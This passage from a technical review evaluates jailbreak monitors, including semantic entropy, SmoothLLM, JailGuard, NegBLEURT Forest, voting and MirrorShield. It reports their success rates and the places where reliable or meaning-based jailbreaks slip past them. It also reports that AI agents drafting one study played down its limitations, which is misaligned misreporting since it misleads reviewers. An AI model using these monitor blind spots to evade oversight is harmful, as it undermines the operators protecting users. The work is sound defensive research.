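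As expected, answers disagreed more at a higher temperature. With five seeds at each temperature, the average share of requests whose answers received more than one label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The disagreement at temperature 0 is partly due to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic, which can change the text even without random sampling.

Twenty samples can still miss rare compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When they sampled one answer per request, their judge model rated none as successful. When they sampled 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, it rated at least one as successful for half of the requests. If p, the chance that an answer complies, were the same for every request, it would be about 0.7%, and five samples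 would include a compliant answer only about 3% of the time. These figures are rough because p probably differs between requests. Luo and Gowda also saw more harmful behavior when they increased the samples per prompt from one to five, but with small models about three samples revealed most of it.

### How reliable are actual jailbreaks?

The top half of the curve matters more for detecting jailbreaks that work. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three automated attacks on 159 harmful requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each combination of attack, target model and judge. They used a beta distribution to describe how the success probability varied between requests. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and can be concentrated in the middle or at either end.

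The table shows how often five attempts on the same request would agree, calculated from their fitted curves. It covers five of the six combinations they tested with one judge, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite. It omits the sixth because the beta curve fitted it poorly. One attack scrambles letters and capitalization at random. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are models trained to produce attacks: ADV-LLM writes text that attackers append to a request, and Jailbreak-R1 rewrites the request.

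| Attack and target model | Average success per attempt | All five fail | Mixed | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 78% | 22% | Under 1% |
| Scrambled text, GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 6% | 59% | 35% |

Disagreement would accompany nearly all of the successes for the scrambled text and Jailbreak-R1. But about half of ADV-LLM's successful answers, against either model, would come from sets in which all five answers succeed, so they would raise no alarm. ADV-LLM's average success rate against GPT-4.1-mini is only a little above that of Jailbreak-R1, but its successes are concentrated in requests where it works almost every time. An attack's average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much disagreement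 it causes.

These estimates probably overstate how much disagreement a monitor would detect. Feng and colleagues generated a new version of the attack prompt for each attempt, so some of the mixed results come from differences between prompts. A monitor repeats one fixed prompt, so on average it should detect no more disagreement than these estimates.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar split: some requests succeed on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely do. In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) found that attack success and token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, usually rise together, while the spread in the answers' meaning often peaks partway through that rise.

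### Disagreement that comes from the judge

All of these studies use a second model or a simple rule to judge whether an answer complied. If those judgments are inconsistent, the model's answers can appear to disagree even when they don't.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, measured how much reported attack success depends on chance. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. When a jailbreak had to pass ten evaluations in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, in which another model repeatedly refines the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%.

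Their statistical model is closely related to the two-outcome model. If each prompt has its own success probability p, the expected share of prompts that succeed k times in a row is the average of p^k. As k grows, this average approaches the share of prompts that always work, so a fall of 12 to 24 points could suggest that many jailbreaks succeed only some of the time.

The researchers attribute the whole decline to the judge because success rates were identical for one evaluation and for ten when they set its temperature to 0. With the judge at temperature 1, 32% of jailbreaks from Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, passed all ten evaluations, compared with 86% at temperature 0. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper mentions a ten-prompt evaluation set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another. Either way, the decline doesn't measure how undecided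 the target models were.

Larsen checked for the same problem using requests where all five answers at temperature 0 were identical. The judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1. In a separate check on these two models, counting only the answers on which two judges agreed lowered the share of requests with more than one label from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the filter removed answers that really were borderline.

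The choice of judge can matter more than its consistency. For the 100-sample test, Nguyen and colleagues also tried a rule that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Under this rule, all 50 requests had at least one success, compared with half under the judge model, but some of the counted answers were incoherent. A runtime monitor faces a similar risk because it usually relies on another model to decide which answers share a meaning.

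### Conflict or unusual wording?

Unusual wording might raise uncertainty whether or not the request is harmful. Steindl and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They argued that safety training works for prompts similar to those it covered, and that their rewording made the requests less like those prompts. Since they didn't reword any harmless requests in the same way, we can't tell from their results whether harmful content contributed to the increase in uncertainty.

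Separating the two explanations requires harmful and harmless requests, each written both plainly and in the same disguise. The four groups of prompts should also match in length and in the kind of answer they ask for. The disguise should raise spread about equally for harmful and harmless requests if unusual wording is the cause, and much more for harmful ones if conflict is the cause. For example, if the disguise adds 0.5 nats for harmful requests and 0.4 for harmless ones, conflict can account for only about 0.1 nats.

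However, a disguised harmless request may also set off the safety training. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that a model can refuse one version of a safe prompt but answer another with nearly the same meaning. Researchers would therefore need to label each answer as a refusal or compliance and split the entropy as above. Conflict should raise H(p), the part that comes from mixing refusals with compliance, while confusing wording should mainly raise the entropy among the compliant answers.

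Jailbreaks may not change uncertainty in the same direction in every model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested whether trends in entropy at an intermediate layer could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and found an average AUROC of about 0.80. Jailbreaks were associated with a downward trend in Llama and Qwen3 but an upward one in Gemma. This entropy is measured inside the model, so the result doesn't directly apply to disagreement among sampled answers, but it is evidence against a general rule that jailbreaks make models more uncertain.

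Another useful control would be a version of the same model that can follow instructions but has had no safety training. If the conflict hypothesis is right, the extra spread should disappear, because this model was never trained to refuse. If the disguised prompts still produced it, unusual wording would be the better explanation.

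## How well does resampling separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests?

*The Consistency Confound* is the most direct test so far of semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures did better. However, the model consistently refused most of the prompts the detector missed, so the miss rate is a poor guide to how often a harmful answer would have reached a user.

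### A study run by AI agents

The paper is one of 48 accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the idea and planned the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran them and drafted the paper. Trehan and Chopra rated the AI share of the design, execution and writing at 95% or more.

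The agents first set out to show that semantic entropy could separate harmful from harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set, better than a basic consistency measure. Trehan and Chopra write that when early experiments failed, the agents switched to investigating why. In the revised plan, the agents predicted that semantic entropy would do worse than simple baselines on JailbreakBench, where they had already seen it fail. The results on a second test set, HarmBench, are therefore a fairer test of that prediction.

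Trehan and Chopra report that people had to identify degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and that the agents played down the study's limitations in their first drafts. At first, the code also ignored a HarmBench field that holds the background text for some requests. The paper later passed the conference's code audit.

### What the miss rate measures

The agents tested models from the Llama and Qwen families. They adapted Farquhar and colleagues' method to group answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment.

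We can't tell from the reported miss rates of 85% to 98% whether semantic entropy did better or worse than chance, because the paper's abstract doesn't give the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A monitor that flagged 5% of all prompts at random would miss 95% of the harmful ones. Flagging between 2% and 15% of prompts at random would produce the whole reported range.

The comparison with simpler baselines is more informative. The revised plan included BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, and the variance of the answers' embeddings. Both give a graded score and need no cutoff for deciding whether two answers share a meaning. If these were the baselines that did better, then grouping the answers by meaning discarded some useful information. They could still be poor detectors, because the method they beat was weak.

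The abstract also describes the method as extremely sensitive to its settings. Small samples are one likely reason. With five answers, semantic entropy can take only seven values. The lowest three are 0 nats when all five agree, 0.50 when one differs from the other four, and 0.67 when they split three to two. Suppose a model complies with a request 20% of the time, and every answer is either a standard refusal or the same compliant answer. An alarm threshold of 0.45 nats would flag the prompt 67% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would cut that to 26%, because the monitor would no longer flag the prompt when only one answer differs. A small change in the similarity cutoff can have an equally abrupt effect by merging two groups of answers or splitting one.

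### Were the prompts jailbreaks?

Despite the paper's title, the agents probably tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. JailbreakBench and HarmBench both supply lists of harmful requests, and researchers can apply their own attacks to these requests. Trehan and Chopra don't describe the agents doing this. The original plan included Tree of Attacks, an automated method that rewrites a request until the model complies, but the revised plan dropped it.

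Models refuse most plain requests every time, so the two-outcome model predicts almost no disagreement for them. The study is therefore good evidence that low spread doesn't mean a request is harmless, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that work about half the time, where the conflict hypothesis predicts the strongest signal.

Larsen's data provide an independent check, because they also come from plain harmful requests, including 385 from HarmBench. At temperature 1, the five samples for a request received differing labels in 13% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 24% with Llama 3.1 8B, with the two Qwen models in between. A monitor that detected every disagreement would still have missed 76% to 87% of the requests. These miss rates are only slightly lower than those in *The Consistency Confound*, even though Larsen used neither embeddings nor entropy.

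Larsen also found that a classifier could partly predict which requests would get inconsistent answers (AUROC 0.73) using only surface features, such as word length and the number of sentences. Requests with several sentences got less consistent answers, and those with obvious danger words such as "bomb" got more consistent ones. These results were exploratory and came from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they suggest that a monitor could miss the most blatant requests while flagging longer or vaguer ones.

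Models also repeat answers that aren't refusals. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For 40% to 79% of the questions, depending on the model and settings, all ten answers fell into a single semantic cluster. On those questions, measures based on sampling had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question received the same score.

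### How many misses would have harmed anyone?

The monitor flagged between 2 and 15 of every 100 harmful prompts. Uniform refusals made up 73% to 97% of the misses, so roughly 3 to 26 of every 100 harmful prompts were missed for some other reason. These misses could include reliable compliance, mixed answers that the embeddings grouped together, or refusals that varied in wording.

Only some of these cases matter if the goal is to catch unsafe outputs. Suppose the monitor flags 10 of 100 harmful prompts and misses 90, of which 80 are uniform refusals. Its recall for attempted attacks is 10%. Suppose also that 5 of the 10 flagged prompts would have given the user a harmful answer. If none of the 10 misses that weren't uniform refusals would have, recall for unsafe outputs is 100%. If all 10 would have, it is 33%. The published percentages fit either case, so an operator can't use them to judge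 how well the monitor protects users.

The share of uniform refusals may be too high. Under the revised plan, a miss would count as a uniform refusal if its answers had a duplicate rate above 0.6 and formed no more than two groups. This rule doesn't check whether the answers are refusals, so matching harmful answers would also qualify. If the agents kept the rule, some of the misses they classed as refusals could have been jailbreaks that worked every time, which are the misses an operator should worry about most.

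### The reviewers' objections

One human expert and two of the three AI reviewers gave the paper a 4, a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong accept. The human reviewer considered the work technically sound and said it identified "a clear and reproducible failure mode", but wanted comparisons with stronger defenses.

One objection was that the agents hadn't tested standard semantic entropy, because they had replaced its entailment check with embeddings. They did this so that the detector would work without access to the model's internals, but an entailment check also needs only the text of the answers. The substitution could have hidden real disagreement, since embeddings can place "I can" and "I can't" close together.

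Entailment still wouldn't have caught most of the misses, because identical refusals score zero under either method. It might flag a few more harmful prompts by separating refusals with different reasons, but that disagreement is unrelated to whether a jailbreak succeeds.

Another AI reviewer was concerned about how the agents had calibrated the detector. This is a more serious problem for the headline figure, since a lower alarm threshold would have led to fewer misses but more false alarms. The same reviewer criticized the narrow range of sampling settings and embedding models, and another noted that two model families were too few.

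The reviewers also pointed out that the paper compared semantic entropy only with other simple measures. It didn't include a detector that reads the answers and judges whether they are harmful. An operator would most want to see that comparison, because anyone who has enough compute to sample several answers can also have another model read them.

### An inconsistency detector with the opposite problem

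Luo and Gowda also used requests from JailbreakBench, but their inconsistency detector had high recall and many false alarms. They tested four small models: distilgpt2, two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a version of Google's Gemma. They sampled one to five answers for each request.

Luo and Gowda's detector simplifies a method from *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's answers with the safe responses it would be expected to give. Their version looks for differences in meaning among the sampled answers. An algorithm called an isolation forest then picks out unusual cases. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the others.

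Luo and Gowda report that the detector had higher recall than their word-frequency detector but consistently low precision, though they give no figures for either. They conclude that inconsistency is "sensitive but not selective". Precision was worse in models with stronger safety training, where most of the variation came from harmless answers.

The two studies used different labels, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers, so a prompt that the model refused every time was a negative case, and the detector couldn't lose recall by failing to flag it. *The Consistency Confound* counted that failure as a miss. The alarm thresholds may also have differed, and any detector can gain recall by raising more alarms.

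The choice of models limits the comparison further. Distilgpt2 is a small text-completion model with no safety training, so disagreement among its answers can't come from a conflict between safety and helpfulness. Weak models also produce rambling text that varies widely between samples, which may have contributed to the false alarms.

The labels are another weak point because Luo and Gowda used simple rules to decide whether an answer was a refusal and whether it contained harmful or instruction-like content. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues showed that a rule that looks for refusal phrases can count incoherent text as a successful jailbreak. This risk is greatest for a model like distilgpt2.

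### Judging the content of each answer

Luo and Gowda's rule for labelling cases could serve as a monitor. A second model or a classifier would read every sampled answer and raise an alarm if any was unsafe. They recommend about three samples per prompt for this kind of audit. Their results don't show how well the rule would work as a live monitor, because they used it to define the correct labels in their experiment.

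Three samples may also be too few for larger models at high temperatures. When Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single sample matched the verdict from the full set about 90% of the time, and three samples matched it about 95% of the time.

The table compares a spread monitor with content judging on the same five samples. It assumes that every answer is either a standard refusal or a matching compliant answer, that any disagreement triggers the spread monitor, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The last column shows how often a simple majority vote over the five answers would give the user a harmful answer.

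| Compliance probability | Spread monitor raises an alarm | Content judge finds an unsafe answer | Majority vote returns a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 41% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 41% | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For prompts that the model usually refuses, the two monitors raise almost the same number of alarms. The content judge does better as the jailbreak becomes more reliable, because the judge doesn't need a refusal for comparison. It also does better on harmless prompts whose answers vary, since a competent judge would pass both the ten poems and the mixed answers to the programmer's question.

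Checking more answers gives an imperfect judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, checking five answers per prompt raises the false alarm rate to about 5%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the rate rises to about 23%. Errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make both rates lower.

If the only goal is to catch unsafe output, the judge could read just the answer the user is about to receive. Extra samples would then help only when the judge misses something in that answer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and its errors are independent. For a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, reading four more samples would raise the chance of an alarm on a harmful delivered answer from 80% to 99.9%. For a jailbreak that works 10% of the time, the chance would rise only to 86%, because the extra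 samples would mostly be refusals. If a disguise makes the judge miss every harmful answer, more samples won't help.

### When a judge learns style instead of harm

Luo and Gowda's own content detector shows that a simple judge can perform poorly. It weights each word or phrase in an answer by how often it appears there and how rare it is elsewhere, and a classifier learns which ones accompany successful jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.702 on answers from distilgpt2, slightly higher than the figure for Gemma reported earlier, but its precision averaged over all levels of recall was only 0.180.

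None of the 50 terms that counted most towards an alarm was explicitly about harm. About a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". In one false alarm, the model had refused to help write a threatening message and then introduced a list of support resources with "here are". The detector could also miss harmful answers written as a story or description. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks of distilgpt2 contained one of the four instruction phrases that Luo and Gowda searched for.

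A trained detector may also fail on answers from another model. Luo and Gowda's detector, trained on the smaller Qwen model, had an AUROC of 0.95 on the larger one but only 0.52 on Gemma, which is close to chance. A version trained on distilgpt2 scored 0.82 on Gemma. These comparisons are very uncertain, because with 4 successes among roughly 200 cases, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.67 is about 0.15.

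These results are a reason to use a better judge, but they don't justify using spread, which doesn't measure harm. A language model given a written safety policy might follow the meaning of an answer, which a detector based on word frequencies can't do.

### Majority voting as a defense

A system can also use repeated samples to choose a safer answer instead of raising an alarm. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting defense that generates three to five answers, classifies each as safe or harmful, and returns one that fits the majority verdict. If the vote is tied, the system refuses or returns the most cautious answer. If it classifies every answer as harmful, it returns a standard refusal.

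Voting helps when the model refuses more often than it complies. With five answers, a majority vote would cut the success rate of a jailbreak that works 20% of the time to about 6%, but it would raise an 80% success rate to 94% by removing the occasional refusal. If all five answers are harmful, there is no safe answer to select. This would happen in 35% of sets of five for the ADV-LLM attack on Llama 3.1 8B, by the estimates drawn earlier from Feng and colleagues' data.

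The standard refusal in Jaiswal and colleagues' version is meant to handle reliable jailbreaks, but it only works if the safety check recognizes the answers as harmful. A check that can do this could block a single answer without a vote, so the vote adds little protection against these jailbreaks.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared voting with four other defenses, using 74 jailbreak and prompt-injection prompts on each of six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Unlike the requests in the JailbreakBench studies, these prompts were real attempts to get around safety training. Some came from online forums, code repositories and earlier research, and the researchers wrote others that combined role-play with instructions to ignore the rules.

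A defense called self-defense had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks. It used a DeepSeek-R1 model to read the user's request, the answer and a safety policy, and decide whether the answer was safe. No attacks succeeded against Qwen3 4B or DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, and about 9.5% succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B. With voting, about 13% to 15% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B. Voting did better overall than a filter that scanned prompts for suspicious phrases, which let through about 42% of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B.

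This is the closest available comparison between repeated sampling and content judging on actual attacks, and it favors having a second model read one answer. It doesn't show how much voting reduced harmful answers, because the researchers tested the models without defenses on a different, easier set of prompts. In that earlier test, 1 of 55 completed answers from DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 8 of 55 from Qwen3 1.7B were harmful.

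Some of the zeros may also overstate how well the defenses work. Jaiswal and colleagues counted an empty response as safe, and Qwen3 4B didn't complete any answers in the jailbreak test without defenses. Its perfect score under self-defense could partly reflect frequent failures to respond. This is less of a concern for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which completed 55 of its 73 answers in that test.

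## Does changing the prompt slightly give a better signal than repeating it?

Repeating the prompt misses jailbreaks that work nearly every time, but such an attack can still depend on its exact wording. If changing a few characters makes the model refuse, eight slightly different versions of the prompt will get mixed answers, while eight repeats would not. An ordinary question should get much the same answer with or without the changes.

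Prompt disturbance is based on the idea that changing the prompt slightly gives a better signal than repeating it. It assumes that attacks are more easily disrupted by small changes than harmless prompts are, which is true of only some attacks.

### SmoothLLM: change the characters and take a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied GCG, an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to the end of a harmful request. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with the open model Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters in the added string could cut these rates to below 1%.

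Resampling the unchanged prompt would have produced little disagreement on Vicuna. If the 98% rate held under random sampling, eight answers would disagree for at most 15% of prompts on average.

SmoothLLM has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each one, by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a continuous patch.
2. Generate an answer to each copy.
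3. Check whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defense has no information about whether there is an attack string or where it is. In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string.

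If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the chance that the vote produces a safe answer is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, this gives 99% when α is 0.8 but only 37% when α is 0.4. The vote works well against very fragile attacks and poorly against moderately fragile ones.

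With more than six copies and scattered replacements, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. The defense was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent text. It reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Making larger changes to the prompt isn't always better. When Robey and colleagues changed a large share of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automated judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak. A monitor that measures spread would have a similar problem, since such a reply is neither a refusal nor an answer. Changing characters also reduced performance on harmless tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7%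 to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) cites this trade-off as a reason to use rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning.

### JailGuard: measure how far the answers diverge

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vote with a measure of spread. It makes eight variants of a prompt, each with one of three changes chosen at random. It adds punctuation 24% of the time, translates the prompt into another language and back 24% of the time, and otherwise inserts a meaningless filler string at random points. The insertions are five times as frequent in the three sentences that contain most of the prompt's common words, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat the names and rules of an invented character.

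The software turns each answer into a vector by averaging its word embeddings, then calculates the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair of answers. Dividing each row of similarities by its sum gives a profile, Qᵢ, of how closely answer i resembles all eight answers. The divergence between two answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their profiles, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

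Dᵢⱼ = Σ Qᵢ(k) ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)), for k from 1 to 8

JailGuard raises an alarm if any pair has a divergence of 0.02 or more.

Suppose seven variants of a prompt get identical compliant answers and the eighth gets a refusal. The largest divergence is 0.13 if the refusal's similarity to the other answers is 0.5, which triggers the alarm, but only 0.012 if the similarity is 0.8, which doesn't. One refusal is therefore enough to trigger the alarm if the embeddings place refusals far enough from compliant answers.

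If an attack is so fragile that every variant fails, all the answers are refusals and the divergence is close to zero. JailGuard therefore has a second rule that raises an alarm whenever all eight answers contain refusal phrases. This rule would catch many of the plain harmful requests that *The Consistency Confound* counted as misses, but it detects unanimous refusal rather than disagreement.

The table shows why the second rule matters. It assumes that the model complies 99% of the time when the attack survives a change and 1% of the time when the change breaks the attack. It also assumes that a spread alarm goes off whenever the eight answers include both refusals and compliance.

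| Chance that a change breaks the attack | Spread alarm | Spread alarm plus all-refusal rule | Majority vote gives a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as resampling) | 8% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 1% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 64% |
| 90% | 60% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% | 8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Measuring spread has its biggest advantage over voting when changes to the prompt only occasionally break the attack. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a role-play jailbreak failed on just one of eight altered copies. SmoothLLM's vote let it through, but JailGuard, which measures spread, flagged it.

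### How well JailGuard worked

The text dataset contained 6,000 harmless questions and 4,000 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks, and the rest were prompt injections, which hide instructions in the material a model is processing to make it do a different task. JailGuard detected 86.1% of the attacks (recall), and 80.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks (precision). It classified 86.1% of all prompts correctly (accuracy). The best version of SmoothLLM classified 74.3% of all prompts correctly and detected 45.0% of the attacks.

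This comparison favors JailGuard. The SmoothLLM baseline looked for refusal phrases, but a failed prompt injection usually produces an ordinary answer. Zhang and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold and the mix of changes using 70% of the dataset, then reported results on the whole dataset, so performance on new attacks would probably be lower.

JailGuard raised false alarms on about 14% of the harmless questions. If attacks made up 2% of traffic, as in the made-up day described earlier, only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Some false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as asking for Telegram group names.

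Recall rose with more variants, from 66% with two to 100% with 32 in a smaller test. But accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants for most kinds of change, because each extra answer to a harmless prompt is another chance for a large divergence. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model gave the same answer to over 70% of the variants, but a few differently phrased replies raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

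The attacks that JailGuard missed show that the fragility assumption fails for jailbreaks that work through their meaning, which can survive any change that preserves that meaning. One was a request, on behalf of a story writer, for ways a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treated this as a normal request, and adding a few stray characters didn't change that.

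### NegBLEURT Forest: from disagreement to distance from a refusal

Sleem and colleagues examined whether the choice of similarity measure was part of the problem. Luo and Gowda later simplified their method, NegBLEURT Forest (November 2025). Sleem's team assembled 161 harmful prompts from two public collections and labelled the outcomes by hand, after finding that many prompts listed as successful jailbreaks didn't work consistently. For each prompt, they made ten variants at each of six levels of alteration, changing between 1% and 25% of the prompt, and sampled ten answers per variant.

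The score for each set of ten answers was the highest average similarity between any one answer and the other nine. If five answers refuse and five comply, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, the score is 4/9, or 0.44. With nine refusals and one compliant answer, it is 0.89, so this score reacts much less to a single differing answer than JailGuard's does.

Cosine similarity couldn't separate successful attacks from failed ones because the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. NegBLEURT, a model that scores how similar two texts are and is sensitive to negation, separated them much better, which supports the earlier concern about embeddings and negation. But the groups still overlapped noticeably once the changes reached about 20% of the prompt, so the researchers decided that the similarity score wasn't enough by itself.

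Their final detector picks out the sentence in an answer that most resembles a refusal or apology, and compares it with about 50 typical refusals using both NegBLEURT and embeddings. An isolation forest then decides whether the answer is an outlier, far from the usual refusals. If it is, the detector counts it as a successful jailbreak. The detector can judge a single answer this way because it doesn't measure spread.

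The table compares this detector with the researchers' own run of JailGuard. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The altered prompts had 25% of their text changed.

| Model and prompts | JailGuard accuracy | JailGuard F1 | NegBLEURT Forest accuracy | NegBLEURT Forest F1 | Successful attacks implied (JailGuard / Forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
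| Llama 2 7B, original | 0.559 | 0.145 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 74 / 76 |
| Llama 2 7B, patch | 0.826 | 0.177 | 0.870 | 0.774 | 25 / 41 |
| Llama 2 7B, insert | 0.826 | 0.222 | 0.870 | 0.769 | 24 / 39 |
| Llama 2 7B, swap | 0.919 | 0.316 | 0.913 | 0.682 | 6 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 0.752 | 0.575 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 65 / 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patch | 0.696 | 0.347 | 0.820 | 0.845 | 54 / 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B, insert | 0.671 | 0.495 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 68 / 83 |
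| Gemma 2 9B, swap | 0.677 | 0.395 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 36 / 84 |

NegBLEURT Forest has the higher F1 in every row, but the last column gives reason to doubt the comparison. Since there were 161 prompts, the number of successful attacks can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. For Llama 2 with swapped text, JailGuard's figures imply 6 successful attacks, of which it caught 3, while NegBLEURT Forest's imply 20, of which it caught 15. The two detectors were evidently not scored against the same labels, perhaps because the model generated new responses to the altered prompts for each detector. The comparison is fair only for the original prompts, where the counts nearly match.

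Accuracy is also misleading when few attacks succeed. If only 6 of 161 attacks succeeded, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 96% accurate, which is higher than either method's accuracy.

A more basic limit is that every prompt in the test was harmful. Any answer that isn't a refusal is then likely to be a successful jailbreak, so a detector that recognizes refusals will do well. A false alarm in this test means mistaking a failed attack for a successful one, so the false alarm rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic. A poem or a recipe is also far from a typical refusal, and the detector can't tell it from a harmful answer. An operator would need another check to decide which prompts were harmful.

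The detector also depends heavily on its list of refusals. Halving the list lowered its F1 on Llama 2 from 0.869 to 0.759 on all the test sets combined.

### The same method, very different results

JailGuard's recall was 86% in its developers' tests. When Sleem and colleagues ran it on the original prompts, recall was 8% with Llama 2 and 42% with Gemma 2. They attribute such differences to missing implementation details and unclear thresholds. JailGuard's 0.02 threshold came from tests on GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues had advised users to retune the settings for their own model.

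SmoothLLM's results vary even more. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless questions. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and it refused 95% of ordinary instructions and 98% of hard benign prompts. Attack success fell to 0.4% on average, but a system that refuses nearly everything will block attacks even if it can't distinguish them from harmless prompts. Differences in the model, the amount of disturbance or the test for a refusal could each contribute to the gap. Operators can't rely on any published false alarm rate for these methods without repeating the test on their own system.

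Sleem and colleagues' version of SmoothLLM had an F1 of 0.985 on the original prompts for Gemma 2, higher than NegBLEURT Forest's, but its F1 on Llama 2 was only 0.171.

### Checks that don't compare answers

Two newer methods also check for consistency, but elsewhere. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with "mirrors", harmless texts with the same length and grammatical structure. For example, a mirror for "He makes a cake" might be about someone reading a book. Because the prompt and its mirror are about different things, their answers can't be compared, so the method compares the model's internal attention instead.

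As a model processes a token, it distributes its attention over the tokens in the prompt. The entropy of these weights, averaged over the model's attention heads, is high when attention is spread widely. MirrorShield calculates this entropy, H, for the prompt p and two mirrors, m₁ and m₂, and takes the ratio

|H(m₁) − H(m₂)| / |H(p) − H(m₁)|

A harmless prompt should differ from a mirror about as much as the mirrors differ from each other, which gives a ratio near 1. A jailbreak should differ more from the mirror, which lowers the ratio. For example, if the mirrors differ by 0.2 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 1.0, the ratio is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2. If the ratio is below the threshold, MirrorShield simplifies the prompt and queries the model again until the ratio rises above it.

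With Llama 2, a threshold of 0.80 correctly classified 97% of 100 harmless and 100 jailbreak prompts. Raising it to 0.90 lowered the accuracy to 75%. Pu and colleagues appear to have picked the best threshold on the same 200 prompts, so 97% is probably optimistic. The ratio could also be noisy, because two harmless differences of 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.67, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

The full MirrorShield defense reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on Vicuna from 73.4% to 3.6%. It stopped working entirely without the requirement that mirrors match the prompt's length. The researchers acknowledge that attention entropy may miss subtle attacks. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using another firm's model usually doesn't have.

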